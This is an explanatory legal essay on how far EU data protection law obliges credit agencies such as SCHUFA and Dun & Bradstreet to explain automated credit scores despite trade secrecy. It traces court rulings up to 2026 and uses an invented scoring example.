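# How much of an automated decision must be explained when the model is a trade secret

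## What the person may ask for and what the firm may protect

Banks, phone companies, employers and public offices across Europe use computer models to decide whom to lend to, hire or pay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to learn how such a decision was made, while EU trade secret law lets the firm that built the model keep its workings confidential. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a customer called CK in the court papers. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness by computer, had rated her too poor a risk. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score,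 said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. Yet the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good.

### From personal data to a refusal

A credit score is a number that predicts how likely a person is to pay her bills. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), describes credit scoring as statistical profiling in which agencies such as SCHUFA, the best known in the country, collect and link personal data to make this prediction, and businesses use it to decide on loans or purchases by invoice.

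The arithmetic can be quite simple. SCHUFA long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a person's characteristics, each multiplied by a factor weight (how strongly that kind of information moves the score), and converts the sum into a probability. Take an invented model with two factors:

z = 4 − 1.5 × (unpaid debts on file) − 0.3 × (house moves in the last five years)

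probability of paying = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with one unpaid debt and two moves gets z = 1.9, which converts to about 87%. If the bank's cut-off is 95%, it refuses her. Without the debt, she would score about 97% and get the loan. With the debt but not the moves, she would score only 92% and still be refused. The agency gets the numbers 4, 1.5 and 0.3 by looking for the values that best separate past customers who paid from those who did not.

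Strictly, the 87% describes a group. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) explained a credit agency's "base score" as the probability that a person will pay, or more exactly as the rate at which a group of people like her meets its obligations. The agency then adjusts the base score for the industry of the business asking and the kind of deal, so one person can have several scores at once. Blasek's lecture slides on SCHUFA, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025), give an example with a base score of 99.62% and industry scores of 9,955 for banks, 9,947 for cooperative banks and 9,988 for mail order. People could get the base score through an access request, but they had to pay for a report to see the industry scores.

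The credit agency computes the score and the lender chooses the cut-off, so each may have only part of the explanation. In practice, the lender often adds little judgment of its own. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021) observed that banks treat a score as an unquestionable fact and usually refuse applicants whose creditworthiness is rated "middling".

A points table simplifies the sum further. Each answer earns a fixed number of points, and anyone can add them up. SCHUFA has been moving to such a score, with twelve criteria, since spring 2026; its older model used more than 250 criteria to produce six industry scores. In a points table, a house move lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. A more complex learned model, such as a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees, has thousands or even billions of parameters,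 the numbers set in training that determine its outputs. In such a model, the effect of a house move may depend on the age of the bank account, the size of the debt and everything else in the file. The firm then cannot look up a single weight for each factor and has to estimate it for the person concerned, using a second procedure that can itself be wrong.

In a remark Blasek quotes, SCHUFA's chief executive, Birkholz, said the company avoids complex AI models because they would reduce explainability. But even with logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, SCHUFA's customers could not find out which facts counted against them or by how much. A published points table also leaves some questions unanswered. In a slide presentation, Blasek points to an entry for three accounts or credit cards that is worth 82 points over 28 days and none over three months, and asks whether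 "our statistics say so" is an explanation or just another black box.

### Two laws that each make room for the other

The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the firm or body that decides how and why to use personal data. The relevant articles work together as follows, in the wording that the Court of Justice of the European Union applied in February 2025.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are taken without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

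Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people about automated decisions without being asked. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to request the information. Under all three, she should get "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

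The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital's list of safeguards includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create obligations by themselves, so the word's placement has caused much argument.

Recital 63 in the preamble also allows for some secrecy. A person's access to her data should not come at the expense of other people's rights, including "trade secrets or intellectual property", but this should not result in a refusal to provide all information. A firm may therefore withhold some information on grounds of secrecy, but not all of it. The recital does not specify how much.

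For what counts as a trade secret the place to look is Directive (EU) 2016/943, whose definition has three parts, all of which the information must meet:

- It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

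The first condition extends to the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so a combination of well-known factors can be a trade secret. Every lender knows that unpaid debts are a bad sign, but a competitor would have to work out that one debt weighs exactly as much as five house moves, as in the invented model. The condition also explains why firms resist even small disclosures. If an agency sends its factor weights to everyone who asks, and nothing stops the recipients from sharing them, the weights will not stay secret for long.

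The second condition is harder for the agencies to meet than they tend to suggest. LG Bayreuth thought the agency's market position probably rested less on its software than on the many businesses that regularly report data to it. A rival who had the formula but not the data could not score many people. This does not make the formula worthless, and the court did not hold that it was, but it affects how much harm disclosure would do.

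Under recital 35, the directive should not affect people's rights under data protection law, in particular the right to access their own data. So each law recognizes the interests the other protects, but neither has a rule for which prevails in a given case.

### Seven levels of disclosure

"Explain the decision" can mean anything from giving one sentence of explanation to handing over a hard drive. The table below lists what a firm could hand over, from least to most, using the invented model for examples where possible.

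| What the firm discloses | In the example | Use to the affected person and those who help her | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model was used | "A computer scored you" | She can invoke her Article 22 rights and ask for a human | None |
| The data used | One unpaid debt, two moves | She can correct a wrong entry | Slight: which data the firm collects |
| The factors ranked | Debt first, moves second | She knows what to dispute first; a consumer group can spot a factor that should not be there | Some help in choosing factors |
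| The factor weights | −1.5 per debt, −0.3 per move | With help she can check the sum; a regulator can look for discrimination | High for a points table |
| What would have changed the result | No debt: approval. No moves: still a refusal | She can contest the point that mattered, or plan for next time | Small from one answer, more from thousands |
| The full formula or source code | The whole equation, or the program that runs it | An expert can check the method; she herself probably cannot | High |
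| The parameters and training data | Every number in the model, and the past customers' records | An expert can rerun the decision and test the model on other people | Highest: a working copy and the means to improve it |

The ordering is only approximate. In a points table, the factor weights are more or less the formula, so a firm that reveals one reveals the other. A neural network's source code may be a few pages of standard programming, from which a competitor would learn little because what the model has learned is stored in its parameters.

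Even in the invented model, the same weight can also affect two people's results differently. An unpaid debt always subtracts 1.5 from z, which lowers the probability from about 98% to 92% for someone who has never moved and from 97% to 87% for someone with two moves. Neither person can tell from the weight alone whether the debt caused the bank to refuse the loan. They also need the conversion to a probability and the bank's cut-off, or a direct statement of what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved, which the technical literature calls a counterfactual explanation.

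More disclosure is not always more useful to the person who asked. The data used will help her if the file is wrong, and a statement of what would have changed the result will help her if it is right. The equation will probably not help her in either case. LG Bayreuth said that the affected person can do nothing with a mathematical derivation, but that third parties interested in the agency's secret could use it.

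A person may have expert help in assessing an explanation. In CK's case, the Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, Dun & Bradstreet was also to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own. A plain-language account is weak evidence for such a check, since a firm can write a clear account that is false. Supplying the list would have raised a different objection, because other people's scores are personal data too.

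### The 2014 ruling and the quarrel over a right to explanation

Before the GDPR, Germany's highest civil court required credit agencies to explain relatively little about their scores. In case VI ZR 156/13, the claimant had at first failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA had passed on incorrect information about her. SCHUFA then sent her a credit report and an overview of the data used in its calculation, and she sued for more. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed her claim on 28 January 2014. According to the summary in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), an agency had to disclose which personal data it stored and which of them it used in the calculation. It did not have to disclose the weights of the individual characteristics or the comparison groups (the sets of people whose payment records it compared with hers). The court reasoned that the legislature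 had meant to protect the agencies' trade secrets, above all the score formula.

The ruling interpreted the German data protection act of the time, and its critics asked parliament to change that act. The state's commissioner, Jörg Klingbeil, objected that people can exercise their rights only if they know how a firm evaluates their data as well as which data it holds. According to a Bundestag paper, businesses and agencies released data in bundles that the people concerned could not understand without further information, and claimed trade secrecy for the weights, the comparison groups and the assignment of people to those groups, citing the 2014 ruling as confirmation.

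The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and scholars soon disagreed about whether it had changed any of this. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that year that the law would in effect create a "right to explanation" of decisions made by algorithms. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, because the word "explanation" appeared only in a recital and the legislature had left it out of Article 22. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a firm collects data, before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so in their view it should mean the same thing. They concluded that people had a more modest right to be informed, and cited the German ruling as a sign of how far trade secrets could limit even that right.

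Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later in 2017 that the articles were enough without the recital. They considered information meaningful if it helps the person use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that a general account of a system could be kept separate from an account of one decision. With the invented model, for example, anyone who has the equation, the cut-off and her own data can work out why she was refused. The argument is weaker when the general account is vague, as firms' accounts usually were, but the problem then is the vagueness rather than the wording of Article 15.

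Selbst and Powles correctly argued that the right exists. In CK's case the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned much as they had, from the purpose of contesting a decision, and found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). Wachter and colleagues also correctly foresaw what would stand in its way. The agency in the Bayreuth case was still withholding its algorithms and weights from people who made GDPR requests. The case law supporting that practice was the 2014 ruling, by then eleven years old and made under a superseded law. The Federal Court ruled on SCHUFA's scores again on 21 October 2026, this time under the GDPR. It set aside judgments that Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) describes as friendly to consumers, and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported.

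## Deciding whether an explanation is owed

In October 2026, the German Federal Court set aside a Dresden appeal court judgment that had ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores. Its main objection was that the appeal court had not found out whether the claimant had lost a contract because of any of them. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that the Federal Court allows a claim to an explanation only where there has been an automated decision in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR. There must be a decision, made by automated processing alone, that affects the person legally or in a similarly serious way.

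The test is easy to apply when a bank runs its own model and its website turns an applicant down within seconds. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The test is harder to apply when one firm calculates the score and another decides whether to lend, which is how most credit scoring works.

### How a score came to count as a decision

For years, a refused applicant who wanted to know why went back and forth between the bank and the scoring agency. Blasek describes a circle in which the bank gives no information about the score, while the agency sends general remarks about scoring and denies having made any decision itself.

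The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act, and she challenged that refusal in court.

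On the first of the three conditions, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed the second, that the calculation was automated. On the third, the Court relied on the national court's observation that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It concluded that an agency that produces a score by computer itself takes an automated decision if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

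The Court stretched the word "decision" to prevent circumvention and a gap in legal protection, according to a summary by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024). If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank, which does owe one, would usually not know how the score was produced. Splitting the work between two firms would then be enough to defeat the right.

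The ruling also changed how an employee at the bank affects the claim. Under an ordinary reading of Article 22, a decision is not automated if an employee has real power to depart from the computer's result. Once the score itself counts as the decision, nobody at the bank can make its calculation less automatic, and the employee's role matters only as evidence of how much the bank relied on the score.

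"Draws strongly" is a vague standard. Suppose a bank buys the 87% score of the invented applicant in the previous section, and its cut-off is 95%. If the bank's computer refuses everyone below the cut-off, the bank draws strongly on the score. The same is probably true if an employee opens each of those files but approves only one in fifty. If the bank looks at the income of people below the cut-off and lends to a third of them, the answer is much less clear, and the Court gave no percentage.

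The test also applies beyond credit. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court adopted it two weeks later in a case about software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work.

### A possible effect is not enough

The same Austrian court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited how far the ruling helps people who cannot show that they were refused something. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a man who had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. The lower court found that a bad report could lead the company's system to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. It considered it enough that the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's customers generally dealt with people.

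The agency appealed, asking whether an explanation has to concern an actual decision or whether it is enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" have contributed to one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the agency. It had already held on 17 December 2025, in case Ro 2023/04/0029, that the mere possibility of an adverse effect does not trigger Article 15(1)(h), and by June it could call this settled case law. The lower court had made no findings about what the mail-order company did with this man's order, so there was no way to tell whether the score had guided a decision or whether that decision had hurt him.

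The court annulled the judgment because the lower court had not established the facts, which leaves the lower court free to ask the mail-order company. It did not say that the man had failed to prove his case. But more than five years after his request, he still had no explanation. The event was by then seven years old, and companies do not necessarily keep records of declined payment options for that long.

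### Who has to prove what happened inside the bank

In a German civil case, the claimant normally has to prove the facts she relies on. If a bank has refused her, she has to prove why, though the bank has usually given her no reasons. Two Bavarian courts dealt with this problem within two months of each other in 2025 and reached opposite results.

LG Bayreuth ruled on 29 April 2025 for a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. The court presumed that the banks had relied on her credit scores, since they had paid for them, and left it to the agency to show otherwise. It thought that banks would very rarely check a refusal individually after a bad report when lending is high-volume and largely automated. It accepted that a bank might treat the score as one of several criteria for much larger loans.

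She first had to show that a particular company had turned her down. The judge went through each enquiry on the agency's list with her. She dropped some, including one for a newspaper subscription that was still running and one she could not identify. The agency said only that it did not know the outcome of the others. The court doubted that this answer was permissible, because the agency has contracts with those banks and could have asked them.

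The appeal court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) took the opposite view in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a notice of 24 June 2025 that it intended to dismiss an appeal. In the court's view, the claimant had to prove that the score was decisive, and the agency did not have to help him, because it had no more insight into its customers' decisions than he did. He argued that people with bad scores do not get loans, but the court considered this a generalisation that proved nothing about his own case.

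His case was weak. The agency had rated his chance of paying at 1.93% or 3.92% in reports to three banks, but he also had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. The agency said that, for the refusals he complained of, it had passed on such facts without a score. A bank hardly needs a statistical model to refuse an applicant with an entry in that register. The court added that lenders also look at income and assets, which the agency has no information about, and that the agency's contracts forbid customers to decide by the score alone.

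These are good reasons to doubt that a score decided one particular refusal, but less convincing reasons to leave the whole burden with the applicant. The agency may not know how the bank decided, but it does business with the bank and has the means to find out. A contract clause shows only what the bank promised, and the bank's software may do something different.

OLG Nürnberg was also strict about the third condition. A refusal was serious enough only if the contract concerned an important part of a person's life and the service was unavailable elsewhere, even on much worse terms. A transport company's refusal to sell the claimant a monthly *Deutschlandticket* on subscription did not qualify, because he could buy a prepaid one. Refusing a customer a particular method of payment would not qualify either. By that standard, the refusal of the Austrian's invoice purchase would not be serious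 enough, and perhaps neither would the refusal of CK's €10 phone contract, since phone companies also sell prepaid cards.

### The Federal Court's presumption

The Federal Court settled the question of proof on 21 October 2026 in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, notes that the reasoning is almost word for word the same in all four. In principle, the burden of proof stays with the claimant. But because three parties are involved and none has all the information, the court thought applying this rule strictly would leave the right without practical effect, which EU law does not permit.

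According to Pfitzer, the claimant therefore has to show two things:

- The agency sent a score about her to a company.
- Around that time, the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about entering into or carrying out a contract with her.

A court will then presume that the score was the main reason unless the agency casts doubt on that. Hubrig calls this the lightning and thunder rule in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*.

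An applicant can usually meet these conditions with documents she already has or can get. SCHUFA's letters to the four claimants listed every score it had sent out in the previous twelve months, with dates, and a rejection email can supply the remaining evidence. The factors that persuaded OLG Nürnberg still count, but SCHUFA now has to back them with evidence, for instance a statement from the bank that it refused the loan because of the applicant's income. The court also rejected the argument that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently, because such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

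The rule will sometimes produce an explanation of a score that made no difference. If the only consequence were a letter, this would be a minor mistake, much less serious than giving no explanation to someone whom the score did exclude. But unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, an agency that admits its score decided the matter also admits that it broke the law. LG Bayreuth awarded its claimant €3,000 in damages as well as the information. The Federal Court separated the two questions as far as it could, holding that a person can claim the explanation whether or not the automated decision was lawful.

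The court expressly departed from six appeal courts (Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart). Three weeks earlier, Janal (2026) had complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that Germany's civil courts had mostly carried on as usual after the European rulings and had found new arguments for their old case law. The number of appeal courts involved supports her complaint.

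### The score that nobody else sees

SCHUFA's base score may fall outside the right to an explanation. SCHUFA told the Federal Court that it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to a bank or shop. If that is so, no company can have relied on it, and the third condition is not met. OLG Nürnberg had already reached this conclusion in a case where the claimant did not dispute the agency's account. The Federal Court left it to the Dresden court to establish the facts.

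The logic is sound, but the result is awkward because the base score is the figure people are most likely to know. In the leading case it was 20.22%, while the probabilities SCHUFA had reported to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The claimant could demand an explanation of that range if the bank had turned him down, but perhaps not of the base score, the only figure SCHUFA had prepared for him to read.

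How much he loses depends on how the scores are related. If an industry score is an adjusted base score, as in LG Bayreuth's account, an agency can hardly explain the industry score properly without explaining the base score. If SCHUFA instead calculates the base score separately and only on request, as OLG Nürnberg understood it, he would learn little from an explanation of it about why a bank refused him.

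### Newer laws with lower thresholds

Several newer laws grant a right to an explanation even when a human took part in the decision. The table compares them with the GDPR and section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Must a computer have decided alone? | Who explains | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Yes, but a score counts if the recipient draws strongly on it | The controller, including a credit agency | May 2018 |
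| Section 37a (Germany) | The making of a score about ability to pay, or for a decision about a contract | Yes, as the German authorities read it | Whoever makes the score | 20 November 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | No | The lender | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | No | The firm or body using the system | Uncertain before 2 December 2027 |
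| Platform Work Directive 2024/2831, Article 11 | Any decision that an automated system took or supported | No | The platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

For an ordinary bank loan, the Consumer Credit Directive removes most of what the applicant would otherwise have to prove. She has to show only that automated processing played a part in the assessment, not that the score was decisive or even that the bank refused her. But the explanation comes from the lender, which may not know how the agency arrived at the score. The Court of Justice wanted to close that gap in 2023, so she may still need her GDPR claim against the agency.

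The directive does not cover every contract for which companies check scores. Under the German implementing text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a seller is generally not granting credit if it itself gives a customer up to 50 days to pay, free of charge. For large online sellers, the limit is 14 days. Many purchases by invoice therefore fall under the GDPR alone.

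The Platform Work Directive sets the lowest threshold for requiring an explanation. A courier can ask about any decision that an algorithm supported, even if a manager approved it. If the platform suspends her account or withholds her pay, it must give written reasons without being asked. Lawmakers evidently no longer wanted workers to have to prove how closely a manager had reviewed the decision.

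Article 86 of the AI Act covers systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, among others, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. It is unclear when the article starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so a refused applicant can hardly count on it before then.

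The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its digital simplification package, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are permitted. It also proposed to let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. The proposal would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h). On 26 November 2026, Germany's data protection authorities were still applying Article 22 in its existing form, as a prohibition with exceptions.

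*Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint resolution of Germany's data protection authorities in the Datenschutzkonferenz, covers the scope of the new German provision on scoring. Section 37a permits scoring under certain conditions, bars the use of age, sex, address data and bank account movements, among other things, and requires whoever makes a score to explain it on request. The wording of that duty does not mention refusal. But the authorities hold that the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because EU law lets national parliaments create exceptions only there. For other scoring, they want firms to consider the section's limits on data when judging whether the processing is lawful, but they do not extend the duty to explain in the same way.

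So the old threshold may return indirectly. Section 37a at least gives the agencies less reason to fight over it, because an agency that meets the section's conditions can now concede that its score decided the matter without admitting to a prohibited decision.

### Asking before anything has gone wrong

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* welcomes the new rule on proof but objects that people can look inside the scoring model only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. Hubrig argues that this reduces a right of informational self-determination to a tool for limiting damage, and that citizens ought to be able to question such systems before being shut out by them. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year could correct an error or close an unused account if she knew what counted against her, but if she can find out only after a refusal, she may already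 have lost the house.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to learn of the "existence" of automated decisions, and it points to Article 22 for the kind of decision it means. "At least in those cases", the firm must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. This wording ties the duty to explain to the serious decisions that Article 22 covers. The condition that the German and Austrian courts apply therefore comes from the Article itself.

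The words "at least" give the critics some support because they set a minimum. Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer's slides record a dispute on this point and attribute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, the view that a firm owes information about the logic for any profiling. But a minimum obliges firms only in the cases it names. It shows that the legislature did not object to broader disclosure, which is weak support for an enforceable right to it.

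The word "existence" provides a stronger argument. An agency whose scores decide thousands of contracts a week is plainly engaged in automated decision-making, whether or not it has yet harmed the person asking. Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there can be any refusal, use the same words. This is a fair argument for a general account of the model in advance, but not for an account of one person's score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has expressly ruled that out, holding that Article 15(1)(h) concerns a score that underlies a specific decision. Someone who wants to understand her own score before she applies for a mortgage has to rely on what the agency chooses to publish or, in Germany, on a court that reads section 37a more generously than the authorities do.

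## Deciding what the explanation must contain

CK, whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10 contract, won a final judgment in 2019 but still got no explanation. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its rating, and the firm had challenged the order. On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the firm had infringed Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR by not explaining the rating, or at least by not giving sufficient reasons why it could not. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city found that the firm had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since she won.

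Unlike a judgment for a sum of money, a judgment for "meaningful information" does not specify what the firm must hand over. The administrative court in Vienna had to work that out, and it appointed an expert to help. The court thought that no one could check the firm's account without everything on the expert's list, which included the formula and other people's scores. It had reason to want a check because the firm had sent CK a good score, which did not fit with the refusal.

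In February 2022 the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires. It proposed a long list of required information, including the input data, their influence on the rating, where the model's parameters came from, and what each of the firm's profile categories implied. It also asked whether the information must enable CK to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The case was on hold until the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

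### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice started by comparing translations of the GDPR rather than adopting either list. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" are closer to "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the German and English words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The Court decided that the information should have all of these qualities. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court made these two words its test. A firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied in using a person's data to reach a particular result.

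The Court then held that a firm cannot meet its duty just by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm also cannot claim that the calculation is too complex to explain. On that reading, a firm that cannot explain its own model plainly is in breach as soon as someone entitled to an explanation asks for one.

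The Court's passage on formulas does not settle whether a firm must disclose factor weights. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, and it cited the data protection authorities' guidelines, under which a firm does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. A firm can explain weights to an applicant without showing an equation. In the invented model from the first section, for example, it could say that an unpaid debt counts as much as five house moves.

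The provisional English text of the judgment requires only that the explanation lets someone see which of her data the firm used. Read alone, this could mean that a list of data is enough. But the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". According to Pfitzer, the German Federal Court also reads the judgment as covering how the firm used the data.

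The longer version fits better with what the Court told Dun & Bradstreet to do. If the profiling behind the refusal produced a different result from the "equal weighting" the firm had described to CK, the firm had to explain the difference, which it could hardly do without saying something about weights.

The Court said less about whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. It said she can check her personal data under the general right of access, and can ask for the profile the phone company received if Dun & Bradstreet withheld it. It did not say that the explanation must contain enough for her to test the model. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but they do not help her recognise one.

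The Court also suggested that the Viennese court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the bank would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the unpaid debt. The Court offered this as one option for profiling of this kind, so other firms may explain their decisions differently.

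### The score without each fact

Two months later, LG Bayreuth turned the suggestion into an order. The claimant had asked for the calculation method, its parameters, the risk classes and the weights. The court gave her something narrower. For nineteen enquiries by banks and other companies, the agency had to tell her:

- the score it had sent
- which of her stored data it had used
- for each item of data, what the score would have been without it

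The court thought this would show her which conduct to avoid in future. The agency had objected in general terms that it needed to protect trade secrets, but it had weakened that objection by announcing that it would answer future requests in a comparable way.

Leaving out one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose the invented model subtracted 1.5 points for having any unpaid debts, however many there were. An applicant with three debts would get the same score after the agency removed any one of them, so each debt would seem to have no effect. The court anticipated this, and requires the agency to remove similar items together and state the resulting score if they make no difference individually.

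The effects of separate factors also cannot simply be added together. Removing the invented applicant's debt raises her score by about 10 percentage points, and removing her house moves raises it by about 5, but removing both raises it by only 11, because a probability has less room to rise as it nears 100%. The agency should warn people about this, or they may think it has made a mistake.

A more serious gap is that the order compares a fact only with its absence, but some facts matter because they could have been better. If an applicant has had a bank account for only two years, removing the account from her file might lower her score. She would conclude that the account had helped her, but would not learn that a ten-year-old account would have helped her more. The Court of Justice spoke of a "variation" in the data, which is broad enough to cover a change in the account's age.

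The claimant in Bayreuth could also learn what lowered her score, but not whether she would have got the loan without it, because that depended on each bank's cut-off.

### Pluses, minuses and the weights between them

By the time the German Federal Court ruled on 21 October 2026, credit agencies were no longer sending replies as bare as the one CK got. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA's letter of 4 October 2023 to the claimant in the leading case gave, for each score it listed, a rating level, a probability of payment and a risk rating for each type of data, on a scale from "++" to "–". Rijo lists the types that SCHUFA used:

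- general data, such as date of birth, sex and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- use of credit
- length of credit history
- in some circumstances, address data

The claimant could not have worked out from this explanation why he scored so badly, even though it looks detailed. He could see a "–" for past defaults and a "+" for credit history, but not how much good history makes up for a default or what had earned him either symbol. The letter also did not explain why the probabilities that SCHUFA had sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%.

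The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim. On 7 October 2025 the appeal court in Dresden partly reversed that ruling. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that most influenced the score, and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly what the number means and how much one can infer from it. SCHUFA did not have to disclose the algorithm.

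The Federal Court held that the letter was inadequate if SCHUFA's scores amounted to automated decisions. SCHUFA would then have to explain the criteria by which it rates each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. The court did not accept a general claim of trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information.

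The duty to address puzzling results may help people more than disclosure of the weights. It requires the agency to read its own letter as the recipient would and notice what makes no sense. The range of scores may well have an innocent explanation. In the Bayreuth case, the agency sent one company four scores on a single day, two designed for banks and two for mail order. If something similar happened here, SCHUFA could have explained it in two sentences.

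It is less clear how precise the weights must be. The court did not require a formula or every step of the calculation, so a comparison in words should be enough, such as "payment defaults count three times as much as recent credit activity". Saying only that payment defaults are "particularly important" would probably not be enough, because the claimant could have guessed that.

None of the four claimants has received an explanation yet. Their cases are back before the appeal court in Dresden, which must first establish whether the scores determined any decisions. The claimants must also rewrite two of their requests, because the Federal Court found "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* ("informative value") too vague for a court order. It added that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

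If the claimants win, SCHUFA will have to explain a model it has since replaced. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the change to 17 March 2026. The rulings still matter because the duty to explain also applies to the new method, as *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* points out. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), which deals with complaints about how transparent and comprehensible the new score is. The dispute has evidently continued even though the new score uses fewer criteria.

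### The German list

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the Federal Court's ruling. Under paragraph 4, in the committee text of the Deutscher Bundestag, anyone who makes a score covered by the section has to tell the affected person on request:

- the personal data and criteria used
- the weights of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria relative to each other, that influence the score most strongly
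- the *Aussagekraft* of the specific score
- the scores made and who received them

The second and third items contain the words that the Federal Court had just found too vague. This is consistent because a statute can be general, while a court order has to state exactly what the defendant must do. But a claimant who copies the statute into her request may lose on that point, which is the problem CK had in Vienna. She will have to ask for something more specific, such as the weights of the five strongest criteria. The claimant in Bayreuth also asked for weights and *Aussagekraft* in the statute's wording, and the court replaced her request for weights with its own, more concrete order.

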